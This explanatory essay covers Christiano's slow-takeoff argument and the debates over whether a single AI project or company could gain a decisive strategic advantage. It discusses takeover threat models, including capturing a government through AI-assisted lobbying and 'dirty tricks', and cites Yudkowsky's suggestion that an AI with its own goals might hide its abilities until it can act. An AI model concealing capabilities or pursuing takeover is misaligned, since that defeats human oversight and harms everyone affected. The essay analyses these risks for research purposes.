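# Paul Christiano on slow takeoff and why no single AI project would lead far

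## What does Christiano mean by slow takeoff?

Slow takeoff is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up the world economy over several years, through many products from many competing developers, before any AI system far exceeds human ability. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people want), set out this view in a 2018 essay. He has since defended it against Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the dangers of AI, who expects a much more sudden transformation.

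Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do roughly all human intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, with each round making the next one faster. If this continues until AI is far beyond human level, the process is called an intelligence explosion, and the resulting AI is called a superintelligence. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world.

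Together, these ideas form the story that Christiano is arguing against. In that story, one project (an organisation or tightly run group that builds advanced AI) builds a system that can do AI research. The system designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one, and so on. Each round takes less time than the last, so a project that began a few months ahead of its rivals ends up vastly ahead of them. Either the project or its AI then has a decisive strategic advantage.

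*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) recounts a 2008 debate in which Yudkowsky argued against Robin Hanson that takeoff would be very fast. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with people building one technology on top of another for decades and no single moment when it all happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had roughly human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own work would make it superintelligent in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

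Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to the summary in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). On that scale, the takeoff Christiano calls slow would probably count as moderate, which has caused some confusion.

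Christiano took up Hanson's side of the argument but did not adopt his expectation that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and by 2021 was at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). He headed the Center when Patel later interviewed him.

### The claim

Christiano (2018) claims in *Takeoff speeds* that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects it to double over eight years before it doubles over two. Both predictions rest on the idea that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already matters a great deal.

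Christiano uses "slow takeoff" to mean that AI will already be very powerful before superintelligence arrives. The word "slow" is unfortunate, because he is not predicting that AI will come late or turn out weak. He and his opponents mostly agree about what a superintelligence could do, but disagree about the period before it. If AI systems in that period are already very powerful, they will affect the world more, and sooner, than if they are weak. He illustrates the difference with the growth rate of the world economy. In a fast takeoff, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In a slow takeoff, it passes through 30%, and strange things have been happening for some time when superintelligence arrives.

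Yudkowsky objected to this framing in his line-by-line response to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He pointed out that "sooner" here means sooner relative to superintelligence, and that the two sides don't agree on when superintelligence will arrive. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. That seems right. Christiano's claim is about the order of events and the time between them, and it doesn't specify calendar dates.

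Christiano also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, and he expects AI that builds better AI to lead to runaway growth. In the 2021 exchange, he sketched a possible explosion that is slow only compared with one that takes a weekend. At some point, AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. It doubles the speed again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

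Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave similar odds in 2022, with 69% on Christiano's version. Christiano later raised his estimate. Replying to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post that questions the output test, he wrote that he had put a fast takeoff at 30% at the time of the essay and would now say 40–50%. But almost all of this probability was now on scenarios close to the border between slow and fast, and his probability for a really abrupt jump had kept falling, to under 10%.

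### The arithmetic of the test

World output here is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If it doubles in *n* years, it grows on average by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Output doubles in | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the pace in 2022) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

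By "complete", the definition means that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year stretch in which output at least doubles.

A brief period of 30% growth is therefore not enough for a slow takeoff, because the world economy would take about three years to double at that rate. Suppose it grows by 3% a year for three years, then by 30%, then by 100%. In the four years before the final one, output grows by a factor of 1.03³ × 1.3, or about 1.4, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. If growth in those four years is instead 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, the factor is about 2.6 and the takeoff is slow.

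Christiano's reply to the forum post contains a simple model of how quickly AI would have to grow to fail the test. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output pushes this just past a doubling, so tripling is close to the border. Tenfold annual growth would fail the test, because the one-year doubling would start when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and the previous four years would have added little more than 12% beyond ordinary growth.

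Christiano thought that AI output was in fact growing more than threefold a year when he wrote this. He still expected several things to slow the takeoff down:

- People and AIs working together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone, so AI raises output before it can replace anyone completely.
- AI research needs new computers and large experimental training runs as well as labour, and these multiply more slowly.
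- Rapidly rising investment drives part of the current growth, and it gets harder to keep scaling once the sums reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

On the other hand, most AI labour might go into AI research itself. Progress could then speed up noticeably when AI systems were doing the work of millions of people, long before they were doing the work of billions. This helps explain why Christiano put so much of his probability near the border. The answer depends on whether a growth rate is somewhat above or below three, after corrections that nobody can estimate well.

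### Has the economy ever broken the rule?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this test to published estimates of past gross world product. For every doubling in *n* years, it checked whether output had already doubled in 4*n* years or less before that doubling started. It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. Output also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less, though the records for that period are sparse. The growth after 1300 AD was nearly another exception, because output doubled in 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before, but it had doubled within 1,200 years in an earlier period.

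For about five thousand years, including during the Industrial Revolution, world output has accelerated gradually enough to count as slow in Christiano's sense, if his definition is scaled to the growth rates of the time. This is decent evidence for him, but there are exceptions from before that period.

The earlier one coincides with the beginning of farming. Farming and industry are perhaps the only two changes in human history on the scale that people expect of AI, and one of them broke the rule. Christiano had meant to set his threshold beyond any historical precedent. He conceded that he was wrong about this, though he doubted that the figures for such remote periods would hold up.

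### Is output the right thing to measure?

Yudkowsky mainly objects that world output might not reflect a takeoff at all. He does not expect growth of 3,000% at any point. In 2021, his central expectation was that growth would stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He argued that AI can improve a great deal without changing output, because regulation and slow adoption hold output back. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. An AI capable of taking over the world would not need anyone's permission. It might also hide its abilities until it was ready to act, which would make the preceding years look quieter than they were.

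Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse to build things. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as areas where better AI could raise output, and he thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such a year, if AI was clearly the cause, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, though his own view did not rule it out. They had trouble turning this into a bet, and both noticed that Yudkowsky could not win it until the world ended.

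Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, has a different objection, which does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. He argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays. Speeding up the entire economy takes AI that is cheaper than human workers, and years of building and selling. Taking control of a government might take one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo notes that European powers had conquered much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth only really picked up around 1850.

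He also describes a case in which one project pulls ahead. A government joins with a leading technology company, takes over the country's major computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI is too expensive to transform the economy, but clever enough to neutralise its opposition. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though a single project has won. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded that the point of no return would come first, because he expects AI products to go from design to use much faster than earlier technologies did.

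In his reply to the forum post, Christiano conceded that takeoff was fairly likely to be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on how one values AI research relative to other intellectual work.

The test is still useful to his argument because he treats output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He needs to show that AI a step short of superintelligence is already worth an enormous amount to whoever has it, and a four-year doubling of the world economy would be hard to explain otherwise. In such a world, the leading project would face rivals that might already have money, weapons and research tools from systems nearly as good as its own, unlike the governments and companies of 2018. But a single company's systems could in principle produce the entire doubling, so slow takeoff alone doesn't rule out a runaway leader. Christiano also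 needs a reason to think that competitors will stay close behind one another.

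## Why would continuous progress and competition keep projects close together?

Christiano argues that weaker AI systems will already be valuable enough to attract money and competitors. Those competitors will use up the easy improvements, so no project will find a huge one alone. Yudkowsky disputed nearly every part of this argument in 2021.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to come before an extremely powerful one because worse versions are easier to build. He adds that the slightly worse AI would affect economic growth and military strength almost as much.

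Yudkowsky accepts that there will be some such predecessor but thinks the claim about its effects doesn't follow. He argues that a predecessor can have 95% of the technology and less than 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer weren't slightly slower planes. No cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He cares most about the case of the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same machinery, but they haven't made 10% as much progress toward reaching the Moon.

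Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness or the ability to do science, and a trait that isn't under selection can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. Developers will be selecting for usefulness throughout, so he expects an AI just short of human level to be nothing like a chimpanzee. He wrote in 2018 that such an AI would almost certainly be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage in the world as it was then.

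Christiano gives a similar answer about the Wright Flyer. Planes had to get much better before they mattered, which is why so few people were working on them at the time, and by the time they did matter, an industry was making them. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares summed up the difference by saying that Yudkowsky thinks AI's Wright Flyer is still to come, while Christiano thinks it was AlexNet, a neural network that drew wide attention for its image recognition in 2012, and that the field is now working slowly towards the equivalent of commercial aircraft.

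Yudkowsky replied that explaining why the human case might not carry over to AI is not evidence that it doesn't. He argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must have opened up chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics all at once. Designs like that are therefore possible, he said, and AI researchers could stumble on one. Christiano suspected that the change was mostly an increase in brain size and number of neurons. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, aren't as intelligent as we are. Christiano answered that they need big brains to run big bodies, and that they seem to have far fewer synapses. They didn't settle this, but Yudkowsky agreed that his views on takeoff would change if brain size turned out to be the main difference.

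I think Christiano's point about selection makes it likely that AI systems will be useful well before they are extremely powerful, but it doesn't show that these earlier systems will be almost as useful as the extremely powerful ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations, which he considers almost worthless economically. How much the last few percent matter probably varies a lot from task to task.

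### Half the money, six months earlier

Suppose a project can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worth it for someone to raise $X/2 to train an AI that would merely transform the world, because they would have made absurd profits for six months. Similarly, he says someone could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, then used it to take the leader's assets.

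Yudkowsky objects that this argument assumes everyone can control the most powerful AI they can build. If they can't, a sensible owner will hold back a nearly world-beating AI, so it will earn little and win no wars. He also expects an AI with its own goals to change its behavior abruptly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so the last small gain in ability makes an enormous difference.

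Christiano's argument also leaves open who the "somebody" is. The project that spends $X/2 in January could be the same one that spends $X in July. If it reinvests its profits, the argument would even explain how a leader pulls away. Earlier AI systems lead to earlier rivals only if several investors see the opportunity and act on it.

### AlphaGo and the easy gains

Christiano expects leading projects to stay within reach of their competitors because big jumps are rare where many people are already working. He says individual projects will often make big gains from a single idea, but a project at the frontier has already made the easy improvements.

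Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this mainly through AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky regards it as a clear break in the trend. Christiano estimated how big the break was. Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year since 1980, a stone being a handicap worth roughly 230 Elo rating points. An early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years before, roughly on trend. But DeepMind's later system, which learned by playing against itself, was about eight stones stronger still.

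That put it about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, so it came eleven years ahead of schedule. Christiano first said five years, but his final estimate was ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger.

Christiano explains the jump by how little anyone had invested before. A single programmer had written most of one leading Go program before a large laboratory took up the problem. Yudkowsky replied that people can always find a graph afterward that makes an event look predictable. That worry is reasonable in general, but Christiano's Go trend came from a report written before AlphaGo existed. His explanation seems plausible to me, though one example can't show that lack of investment was the only reason for the jump.

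Christiano expected that anyone who tried to do the same with AGI would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars in research. In 2021, he put research spending at around $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, so his argument depended on spending growing a lot, but fairly gradually. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if the field went from $100 billion of research in its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year.

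### Mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement

Christiano argues that AI systems will be mediocre at improving themselves before any of them is great at it. This is his reply to the usual argument that a small lead could turn into a huge one through recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky thinks this misunderstands feedback loops, and his example is a nuclear pile. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each one causes. At a factor of 0.999 the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it explodes. Over 10,000 generations, one unit of activity becomes:

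- 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005 units in the first pile
- 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000 units in the second

A 0.2% difference in the factors makes one result almost 500 million times the other, so Yudkowsky is right that a tiny improvement in design can produce a huge change in output.

Christiano has a better reply than his slogan about mediocre AI. He says that if some system could explode in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could explode in a month, and the explosion would have started with that one. The growth of a nuclear pile gives him some support. If activity is multiplied by 1.001 each generation, it takes 693 generations to double. At 1.01 it takes 70, and at 1.1 only 7. A pile just over the threshold therefore takes many generations to explode. Each generation in a real pile lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so even 693 of them pass quickly. But if a generation of AI research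 took a day, 693 of them would take almost two years.

A lot depends on how quickly developers get from just over the threshold to far beyond it. Christiano considers how long each AI system would take to explode without human help, and his natural guess is that this time halves every year. At that rate, it would fall from a month to a day in about five years. Yudkowsky doubts that progress would look like this. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the discussion, suggested that both men think early AI systems would never explode. Yudkowsky then expects the time to fall from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expects it to fall to something long and keep shrinking.

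Christiano also argues that the first explosion should be slow. Human researchers keep improving AI, so AI working alone should overtake them when it is about as fast as they are. That should happen when AI can double its capabilities in something like a year, well before it can do so in ten seconds. This argument seems convincing if AI's contribution to research grows smoothly. Christiano accepts that it fails if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, and then suddenly start. He thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely in that case.

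### Is the path to AGI a secret?

The objection most relevant to leads is Yudkowsky's claim that Christiano's argument requires a world without secrets. The investor Peter Thiel uses "secret" to mean something important that can be found out but that few people know or believe. Yudkowsky says the argument fails if someone can spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anybody else has spent $100 million on it. To rule that out, many powerful actors must know the path, know how profitable it is, and have started investing as soon as it was worthwhile.

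Yudkowsky thinks that such a world is possible but that we don't live in it. In that world, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared, because investors would have worked out their value in advance. Huge total spending on AI doesn't solve the problem either, since most of it could go to work slightly off the key path. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, and none of them had built another AlphaGo.

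Christiano also gives examples of companies with leads. He thinks only DeepMind knew how to put together something as complicated as AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had an advantage over its competitors, as Intel did before it. TSMC is the more awkward example for Christiano because he expects AI to resemble industries like semiconductors, where billions of dollars of competing investment had not made the companies equal.

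Christiano gave his answer in the later dialogues. He has two beliefs and thinks that either one would do much of the work:

- It generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, so small ideas rarely have big impacts by themselves. He considers this a strong empirical fact about technology.
- When the returns are bigger, more people are generally working on the problem. He considers this a slightly weaker fact about sociology.

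Christiano thinks secrets can exist, but mostly in small fields where finding them isn't worth much. Yudkowsky agrees that doing things often takes a lot of work, but says this might mean 20 or 200 people, and he thinks core research groups often don't scale well past 50. Christiano's argument depends on the work being so expensive, and paying off so steadily along the way, that several parties will already have spent large sums on it.

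Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a different worry about secrets. He didn't see how he could give more than a 5% chance to the kind of jump Yudkowsky describes without giving the same chance to countless startups that say they are about to revolutionise their industries. Thiel has funded many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to achieving them. This is a good reason to be sceptical of any particular secret, but a weaker reason to think that nobody will find one, given how many people are looking.

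Yudkowsky also asked about Nvidia, whose graphics chips are the standard hardware for AI. Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling them at ten times what they would otherwise cost. He said this lead hadn't been worth much in the past, because Nvidia hadn't sold many chips, and he expected the markup to shrink. But he had also expected Google to compete harder for this market, and he admitted that he was wrong about that. This seems to support Yudkowsky's side, since the opportunity was well known and Google was very rich and had its own AI chips.

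### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) offers some evidence from outside AI. It covers 38 technological trends and defines a large discontinuity as a single advance worth at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Fifteen trends had one. In twelve of them, or 32% of all the trends studied, the earlier trend was clear enough for AI Impacts to call the jump robust. Ten events accounted for these robust jumps.

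The true frequency is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met the stricter standard, 8% of the technologies would still have had such a jump.

Some of the ten events fit Christiano's account because the jump was in something that people had little reason to improve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. It was not much use as a weapon and seems to have been meant mainly to frighten Parisians.

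Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. Earlier explosives had reached about twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times, a jump that AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress. But the group found no clear jump in explosive power *per dollar*. The jump by weight did at least go to a very large spender. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, according to Grace, and Christiano notes that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

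The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Once they could, they crossed at around four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace calculates that if the Wright Flyer had been able to fly that far in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. This supports Yudkowsky on thresholds but is less helpful to him on secrets, since several teams were competing for a newspaper's prize for the crossing.

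The study is very coarse evidence about AI projects, though, because it only records jumps of at least ten years of progress. It found none in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none when AlexNet appeared, but it would also have missed a project five years ahead of everyone else.

Even after a big jump above the trend, a project can have a short clock-time lead over its competitors, meaning the time the second project needs to reach the point where the first is now. When researchers discovered a new family of superconductors (materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough) in 1986, the record temperature was about 30 kelvin. More discoveries followed, and the record passed 90 the next year and reached about 125 by 1988. But a working replacement for the first transatlantic telegraph cable took eight years, mostly for lack of support.

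### How much depends on investment?

Without the assumption about investment, Christiano still has a decent case that weaker AI comes before stronger AI, and that slow self-improvement comes before fast. But one project could own every system in that sequence. His claim that rivals will be close behind also requires investors to recognise the right path early and fund several projects on it. In a comment on the dialogue, he wrote that he constantly sees evidence for Yudkowsky's view, including AI laboratories that fail to invest in scaling, but that he sees significantly more evidence against it.

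Yudkowsky questioned whether competing AI projects would stay close together, pointing out that even Steve Jobs, with Apple's money to spend, couldn't find a successor who was 90% as good at his job. Christiano said he would rather forecast AI from the history of AI and other technologies than from the differences between people. The researcher Carl Shulman also used past data, including the usual lead times in innovation, which led him to expect cutting-edge technology to be months to a few years ahead of its followers, often with one clearly dominant firm. I find this more believable than either near-equal projects or a leader that nobody can catch, but a lead of a few years could matter a great deal if AI is improving very quickly.

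## Could a short lead still be enough to take over the world?

Christiano wrote in 2018 that a project 12 months ahead in AGI could perhaps get a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought the world would be changing so fast by then that getting 12 months ahead would be about as hard as building airplanes 30 years early. In the future he expects, a year's lead would matter more than it does today, but it would also be harder to get. The dispute is mostly about which effect is bigger.

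### Thirty years in the industrial era

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could still become able to take over the world even if Christiano's picture of the future is right. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thinks that at any time since the Industrial Revolution began, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, less than four months should be. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

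His evidence for the 30 years is mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. A commenter doubted this, because the German army would have run out of fuel in a world that couldn't supply it. The commenter added that the American invasion of Afghanistan ended in political defeat, even though Afghanistan's serious weapons mostly dated from a war that ended in 1989. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* cites the Gulf War as a case where a lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive, against what was then the world's fourth-largest army. A 30-year lead probably wins most wars, but winning doesn't guarantee control of the country afterwards.

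Kokotajlo argued that a project can lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, in reply to the common objection that no single project can innovate that fast. In his model, each project either publishes a discovery, which lets everyone use it, or keeps it to itself. The project with the most unpublished discoveries then knows more than any other, even if the others together discover far more.

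Leaks or the need to earn money could undermine a short lead. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since the employees and spies would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than a single company. As for money, DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

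He saw at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would be able to take over in Christiano's kind of future, whether or not it chose to. In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months, which he equated with a 15-to-150-year lead in the industrial era. By his own conversion, six months should equal 5 to 50 years, and would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

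### Would a project that hoards its discoveries keep up?

Christiano replied in the comments that a short lead wouldn't be enough. A company lets others use its technology because they pay for it, and it spends the money on developing more. A project that refuses to sell earns less, buys fewer computers and falls behind. Kokotajlo's model also left out that companies pay to use each other's private technology. A project that kept its own technology to itself would need to sell something to afford that access.

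Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run, because investors or a rich parent company can support a project for years. But he acknowledged that if AI is making the economy grow very fast, the people who can afford to fund a leading project one year will be relatively poor a year or so later, unless they have shared in the boom. He suggested that a government could get around this by taxing the whole economy and spending the money on one secretive project.

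Another commenter suggested a simpler solution: selling the use of the technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This seems like a serious problem for Christiano's argument, since a company can sell access to an AI model in the same way. But this doesn't protect the secret perfectly, because competitors can train their own models on the AI's output.

Christiano also doubted that a few clever people talking to each other drive most progress in AI. He gave more weight to computing power, energy, data and other software. Kokotajlo asked whether a project could then win by having more computers than any single rival. Christiano replied that having more than all its rivals combined would take a large share of the world's spending, and that anyone who could afford this would be more like a coalition of states than a project. He argued that if a much smaller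 project could take over the world just by being bigger than each competitor, investors would have made a gigantic mistake by not putting more money into it.

Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo was surprised by how much they agreed on this. They still disagreed, mainly about whether a company could do the same.

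Whether a short lead is enough depends a lot on the project's size. As one commenter pointed out, the 30-year figure comes from countries that were already a noticeable fraction of the world, while a project spending a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double almost 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of how close someone is to taking over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, and three years later he ruled the region. Francisco Pizarro then did much the same in Peru, so Cortés's success probably wasn't just luck.

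### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in early 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead and that none of the commenters had noticed. He had measured the capability lead, meaning how much more the first project can do than the second at the same moment, in hoarded ideas, and had confused it with the clock-time lead, meaning how long the second project would take to catch up. If everybody starts innovating ten times faster, a stock of hoarded ideas that was worth three years is worth less than four months.

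He explained this with two identical cars on the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens to projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides 90% of the first car's acceleration. The wind helps the second car at the same moment as the first, not three seconds later, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

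Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of all progress, keeping a 3-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century. Christiano had made a very similar point about airplanes.

He still thought that the lead needed for a takeover gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that a company might well start out with a lead of that length. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to take over. He also thought a company could use AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks to take control of the US government without having to fight it. He usually imagined that the company's own AIs had already taken over the company.

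This last possibility is hard to rule out with Christiano's arguments about trade and computing power, because a company could capture a government without being bigger than its competitors, let alone the rest of the world. It would, however, need to be far better than its competitors at influencing people.

### A rival three months behind

Christiano's 2021 timetable can illustrate how much depends on sharing. In it, AI research doubles in speed, doubles again six months later, and doubles again three months after that. If the wait keeps halving, research runs at 32 times its original speed 11.25 months after the first doubling.

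Suppose this describes a single project whose AI only its own researchers can use, and that a rival follows the same path three months later. The third column below gives the rival's speed, counting only completed doublings. The last column covers a different case, in which AI speeds up everyone equally and the leader starts out ahead by three months of research at the old speed.

| Month | Leader's speed | Rival's speed if nobody shares | Time to make up the head start if everyone shares |
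|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4× | 2× | 23 days |
| 9 | 8× | 4× | 11 days |
| 10.5 | 16× | 4× | 6 days |
| 11.25 | 32× | 4× | 3 days |

Without sharing, the rival works at half the leader's speed at month 9 and an eighth of it at month 11.25, even though it remains exactly three months behind in calendar time. With sharing, both projects always work at the same speed, so the leader's head start remains worth three months of research at the original speed, rather than 30 years, and the time the rival needs to catch up shrinks to about three days.

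Christiano's timetable was for the whole field, so he was assuming something like the last column. This seems reasonable while AI companies sell their best research tools to everyone, but much less so if a company keeps its best models for its own researchers, because that company then gets most of the research speedup from AI.

The gap in the third column can't keep growing like this, however. Research speed in the timetable is 24/(12 − *t*) after *t* months, so it would be infinite at month 12. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines growth of this kind. A common model is

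d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *A* is the AI's capability and *k* and *r* are constants. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, and reaches infinity on a finite date if *r* is greater than 1. Christiano's timetable has *r* = 2 and *k* = 1/24, if research speed stands in for capability.

Forethought argues that this model neglects the generation time, which is the time it takes one AI to help build a better one. Growth can't head towards infinity unless this time falls rapidly towards zero, and faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when it stopped falling. If the doublings in the table never took less than a month and a half, a rival three months behind would settle at a quarter of the leader's speed, which is still a big disadvantage. Forethought still expects self-improving AI to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome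 more likely. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could effectively get a decisive strategic advantage from a large enough intelligence explosion, unless others quickly stopped it.

### Does a lead grow or fade?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled this for RAND, an American policy research organisation. The model tracks the gaps between two competing economies in AI quality, adoption and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. In thousands of simulations with very different assumptions, either the lead faded as technology spread, or even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance.

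In the model, dominance didn't require AI that improves itself. Selling products and reinvesting the profits could be enough. This complicates Christiano's argument, because he expects ordinary companies to outgrow a hoarder in the same way, and the process could entrench whichever company sells the most. The follower could do much more to prevent dominance by acting early, and acting usually didn't help once an intelligence explosion was under way. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and operate reliably, and it's about economies, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a company is to take over the world.

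Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) also considers whether one country could win through economic growth alone. If AI makes larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output should end up with nearly all of it. If it starts with less, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but Forethought thinks it could get past half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%.

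The leader would then have to stop its technology from spreading, and Forethought is most uncertain about this step. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and foreign factories would build the new machines. Christiano's point about trade applies here too, and it seems stronger for physical goods than for AI research, because a customer who buys a robot can take it apart, while a company can keep an algorithm on its own computers.

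A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that secrets would become much easier to keep once AIs replaced human researchers, because no humans would know anything worth leaking. A head start of years would then definitely be enough for even a small nation, and months might be, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The reply was that software progress would eventually slow, and other countries would get AI about as good while factories and robots still had years of growth ahead. The commenter agreed that the other countries might nearly catch up in that case.

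Forethought considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could take over the world with a short lead. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before it lost that monopoly. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that capital might grow faster than it had estimated after an intelligence explosion in software, so it now finds the scenario more plausible.

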